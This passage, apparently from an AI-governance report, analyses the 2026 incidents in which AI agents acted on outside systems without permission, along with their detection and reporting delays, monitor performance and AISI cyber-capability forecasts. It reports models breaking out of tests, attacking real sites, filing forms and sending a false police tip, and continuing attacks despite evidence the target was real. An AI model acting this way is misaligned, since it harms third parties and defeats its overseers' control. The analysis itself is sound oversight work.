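| Open | The checking date has not passed | Not yet |

For example, if a model finds a flaw in a power company's software and testers show that an attack on it works, the alarm was real, even if the company repairs the flaw before anyone attacks.

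Suppose 40 alarms have passed their checking dates. Six are confirmed, four averted, 18 refuted and 12 unresolved. The predictive value is 25% if all the unresolved alarms were false and 55% if all were real. Leaving them out gives 36%, but that can mislead, because defenders may have acted fastest on the most convincing alarms, which may make those alarms the hardest to check afterwards. The central body should publish the range. If analysts give each unresolved alarm a 40% chance of having been real, they can add a best estimate of 37%.

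Defenders who acted on a warning can sometimes be compared with those who did not. Suppose 200 companies repair a flaw after a warning and 50 do not, and attackers exploit the flaw at five of the 50. At the same rate, they would have hit 20 of the 200 if those companies had not repaired it. This could be an overestimate if the 50 had weaker security in general, or if attackers turned to them because the others had repaired the flaw.

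Warnings that led to a response are in one way easier to check for AI than for disease. Health workers who stop an outbreak cannot rerun it to see what would have happened without their response. A developer that restricts a model it considers dangerous can keep a copy and let independent testers examine it with the safeguards off. Those tests can establish whether the model had the dangerous capability, but not whether anyone would have used it to do harm.

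## How early or late the warnings of 2026 came

Between July and October 2026, several AI developers and one government institute disclosed incidents in which AI agents had acted on other organisations' computers without permission. Many of the dates are public, and they show how long each stage of a warning took. The UK AI Security Institute had also estimated how fast AI was improving at cyberattacks, and those estimates can be checked against the performance of later models.

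### The incidents and their dates

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Victim or authority told | Made public | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: a breach during a cyber test | January | August | Unclear | September | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: three more breaches during cyber tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of three victims reached) | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google: Gemini test | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | Unclear |
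| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July (victim), 20 July (OpenAI) | By 21 July | 16 July (victim), 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| UK AISI: its own test of Claude Mythos 5 | 25–28 July | Unclear | Unclear | 4–5 August | UK AISI |
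| Anthropic: 20 visa forms | May 2026 and an August | Late September | 8 October | By 9 October | Anthropic |

The dates for the three breaches come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The Philadelphia dates come from the police statement in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

News reports disagree about when the model sent the 20 visa forms. According to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), a State Department official said that it sent 19 in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates the single form to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2026. Sky TG24's *Modello IA di Anthropic invia falsa segnalazione su omicidio irrisolto* (2026) gives no year but lists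 August before May, which fits the first account slightly better. Anthropic took more than a year to notice the 19 forms if the first account is right, or one to two months if the second is.

The table leaves out a group of incidents on US government websites, which OpenAI disclosed on 25 September without giving exact dates. The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026) says they happened without the company's knowledge. Transluce found some of the activity in its own investigation, including a failed attack on an Education Department site, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*. Transluce could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI.

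### Where the time went

Five of the incidents have dates precise enough to separate the detection delay from the reporting delay. Where only the month is public, the table below gives the shortest and longest possible delay. It treats an incident as discovered once the developer knew about it. Of the visa forms, it includes only the one from May 2026, because both accounts agree on that date.

| Incident | Detection delay | Reporting delay | Share of the time that passed before discovery |
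|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three breaches (the earliest) | 85–114 days | 3 days | 97% |
| Medicare portal | 44–74 days | 10–40 days | 52–88% |
| Hugging Face | 7–9 days | 1 day or less | At least 88% |
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days | 89% |
| Visa form from May | 113–152 days | 8–17 days | 87–95% |

In every case, more than half of the delay passed before the developer knew that anything had happened. If Anthropic had told the victims on the day it found the three breaches, it would have shortened a delay of roughly three months by three days.

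The Medicare incident is the only case where slow reporting may have mattered almost as much as slow detection. If OpenAI learned of it at the start of August, it waited nearly six weeks to tell the Australian government. Sam Altman admitted in September that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents.

Anthropic already had the evidence it needed, including records of the earliest breach that had been in its files since April. It began reviewing its test records on 23 July, saw signs of trouble the same day and had identified all three breaches by the next day. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner.

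Victims rarely noticed the incidents themselves. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected the breaches. The Philadelphia police website flagged the false tip as spam, so investigators did not see it and nobody there recognised it as an incident. Only Hugging Face is known to have raised the alarm before the developer did. A network that relied on reports from victims would have missed most of these incidents.

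A quick search of the records can also miss a breach. In July, Anthropic used AI agents to scan about 141,000 test runs, but left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while preparing records for METR, and it contained the January breach. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other breach as serious as the first four.

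Anthropic has since tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three breaches it disclosed in July. Its live monitors reliably flagged the behaviour, but a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the breach that worried the company most. Anthropic already understood these incidents, so the tests are weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle a new kind of misbehaviour.

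### How one report led to others

Hugging Face's public report on 16 July led to much of what followed. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later and disclosed this on 21 July. In response, Anthropic started a review that found the three breaches within three days of OpenAI's disclosure. After Anthropic widened the review, it also led to the cases the company disclosed in October, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

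This is good evidence that sharing incident reports helps other sites find their own problems. If Anthropic had found the January breach within a week and told other developers, they would have had about five months to check their own tests before the attack on Hugging Face. The warning might not have prevented that attack, because the two incidents had different technical causes, but it could have led OpenAI to watch its agents more closely. Anthropic would probably also have found the open connection behind its later breaches.

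UK AISI disclosed its own incident within 7 to 11 days of the test runs, faster than any developer except OpenAI in the Hugging Face case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for the test. The runs began four days after OpenAI's disclosure, when testers had good reason to read their logs carefully. The institute's speed may therefore reflect the timing as much as better monitoring.

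### What the disclosed cases leave out

All of these delays are for incidents that somebody found and made public. A company that never searched its records would have nothing to disclose and might look safer than Anthropic, which searched hundreds of millions of records.

Comparing developers requires knowing how many tests each ran as well as how many incidents each had. Anthropic's July review found six affected runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Few other disclosures allow this calculation. The rate is uncertain because the review missed a breach, and it applies only to cyber tests in which the model might have reached the internet.

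Some known incidents also stay private. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control* reports that OpenAI notified "dozens" of organisations its agents might have affected and let each decide whether to go public. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Anthropic withheld the organisations' names from its October report, in some cases at their request. It also did not say how many incidents it had found.

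First disclosures can also be incomplete. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* reported that independent investigators had found rogue activity by OpenAI's agents that the company had not previously disclosed, involving more than ten further websites. OpenAI expects its review of its agents' past activity to take months, according to Lidovky.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila 53 obrázků uživatelů bez vědomí firmy, na stažení souborů pracuje*.

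The measured average delay for recent incidents is almost certainly too short, because the incidents that take longest to find are not on the list yet. For example, if developers found half of all incidents after a week and the other half after six months, the true average would be about three months, but anyone who looked only at incidents from the past three months would see an average of seven days. Statisticians call this problem *right truncation*. Because of it, a fair comparison of the incidents of summer 2026 with those of spring has to wait until well into 2027.

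The disclosures may also include false alarms. Báo Quảng Ninh's *OpenAI thừa nhận sai sót của các mô hình AI* reports OpenAI's explanation that a notice to an organisation did not mean a security breach had occurred, and that most of the activity under review was agents browsing public information. The dozens of notices should therefore not be treated as a count of attacks, and some recipients may decide that nothing worrying happened. OpenAI was still right to notify them, because the recipient can often judge the effect on its own systems better than OpenAI can.

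After the July disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two announcements in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. That was reasonable at the time. By the end of September, Google and Meta had disclosed incidents too, so the problem wasn't confined to one or two companies. How often such incidents happen is still unknown.

### How much notice the cyber forecasts gave

UK AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. In May, AISI reported that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had since substantially exceeded both trends (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

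The two estimates imply very different amounts of time to prepare for an attack. Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. Defenders who expected trouble when models could do tasks eight times as long would have thought in November that they had two years, and in February that they had 14 months.

The new models were far ahead of the trend. The institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, could complete 16-minute tasks. Progress from 16 minutes to eight hours would have taken roughly 39 months at the November pace and 23 months at the February pace. Yet in the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt.

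Six tasks are too few to measure the model's capability precisely. A model that could solve only 61% of such tasks would still have a 5% chance of solving all six. The institute had also timed few human experts on the tasks, and the longest task took only 12 hours. But it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, so the results understate what models can do with a larger budget. There is strong evidence that progress was faster than both estimates, but it is not precise enough to show by how much.

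AISI says that its trend line "is not a future prediction", so it would be unfair to call the November figure a failed prediction. But governments use such figures to prepare, so planners need to know which way they tend to be wrong. Both estimates of the pace were too slow. If a site testing every three months had used the November pace to set an alert below a danger threshold of 40 hours, it would have set the alert at about 31 hours. At the February pace, a model just below 31 hours at one test would have passed 40 hours about five weeks before the next.

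The lead time depends on which event the warning was supposed to prepare defenders for. The table compares two: the release of Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April and the attack on Hugging Face in July.

| Warning from UK AISI | Date | Lead time before Mythos Preview | Lead time before the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 8 months | November 2025 | About 5 months | About 8 months |
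| Doubling every 4.7 months (internal) | February 2026 | About 2 months | About 5 months |
| Public test results for Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None | About 3 months |
| Published update on the trend | May 2026 | None | About 2 months |

The November estimate came early enough to be useful but overstated how much time defenders had. The February estimate was closer, but the institute didn't publish it until May. Officials may have seen it sooner, but everyone else got it about three months late. At the growth rate it estimated, that was long enough for task length to grow by more than half.

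In April, Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that the model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The capability already existed by then, so the only lead time left was the time until attackers could get something similar. By May, a second developer's model, GPT-5.5, had completed the same simulation in three of ten attempts, though both companies still controlled who could use their models and with what safeguards.

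Real networks are harder to attack than the one in this simulation, which had no active defences and in which the model started with a foothold. Three months may be enough for a well-run company to repair its most exposed systems, but a hospital or a small supplier with old software would need much longer. Defenders could not learn from the forecasts which systems were most at risk or that a developer's own test might be the source of an attack. The institute's trend was a good reason to strengthen defences in general, and the British government's cybersecurity centre published advice on using AI to find weaknesses.

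### Serious warnings or engineering failures

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is among those who see the 2026 incidents mainly as engineering failures. In their view, developers ran powerful software in badly controlled tests, and the remedy is better isolation, clearer instructions and closer monitoring.

A mistake in setting up the tests gave Anthropic's models internet access, although the models had been told they had none. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four breaches. The model that sent the false police tip had been told not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but its instructions did not forbid submitting forms. Anthropic said the incidents in its October report had "minimal real-world impact".

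In July, Anthropic described its three breaches as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. It withdrew that judgement in September, after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. Mythos 5's behaviour hardly changed when it was given clearer signs that its surroundings were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task.

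One detail from July also became less reassuring. Anthropic's newest model, an internal research version, had stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real. When the company reran that test from various points, the model usually continued the attack. Anthropic now thinks the first result may have been luck.

In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The improvement suggests training can reduce the problem, but 30% is still far too high for a model that might be connected to real systems by mistake. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so they might behave better in reality.

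The incidents were also less alarming than they could have been. Anthropic found no sign that its models pursued their own goals, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. METR is investigating the same breaches independently, and its findings will be more reliable than a company's assessment of its own product. The attack on Hugging Face was worse because it involved hundreds of agents that had broken out of a test environment OpenAI had tried to seal. Altman called it the most serious incident so far.

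The engineering explanation is convincing for the visa forms and the police tip, where clearer instructions might well have been enough. It is much less convincing for Mythos 5 and Hugging Face, because a mistake in a test can explain how a model reached an outside system but not why it kept attacking despite good evidence that the system was real. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* makes the similar point that the model stuck to its assigned task but relied on a false premise, which it defended against the evidence.

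Anthropic took about six weeks to change its mind about the cause, even with full access to its own records. A central body that had closed the case in July as an operational failure would have missed the more worrying explanation. Such a body should therefore treat a developer's first account as provisional and reopen the case when new tests contradict it.
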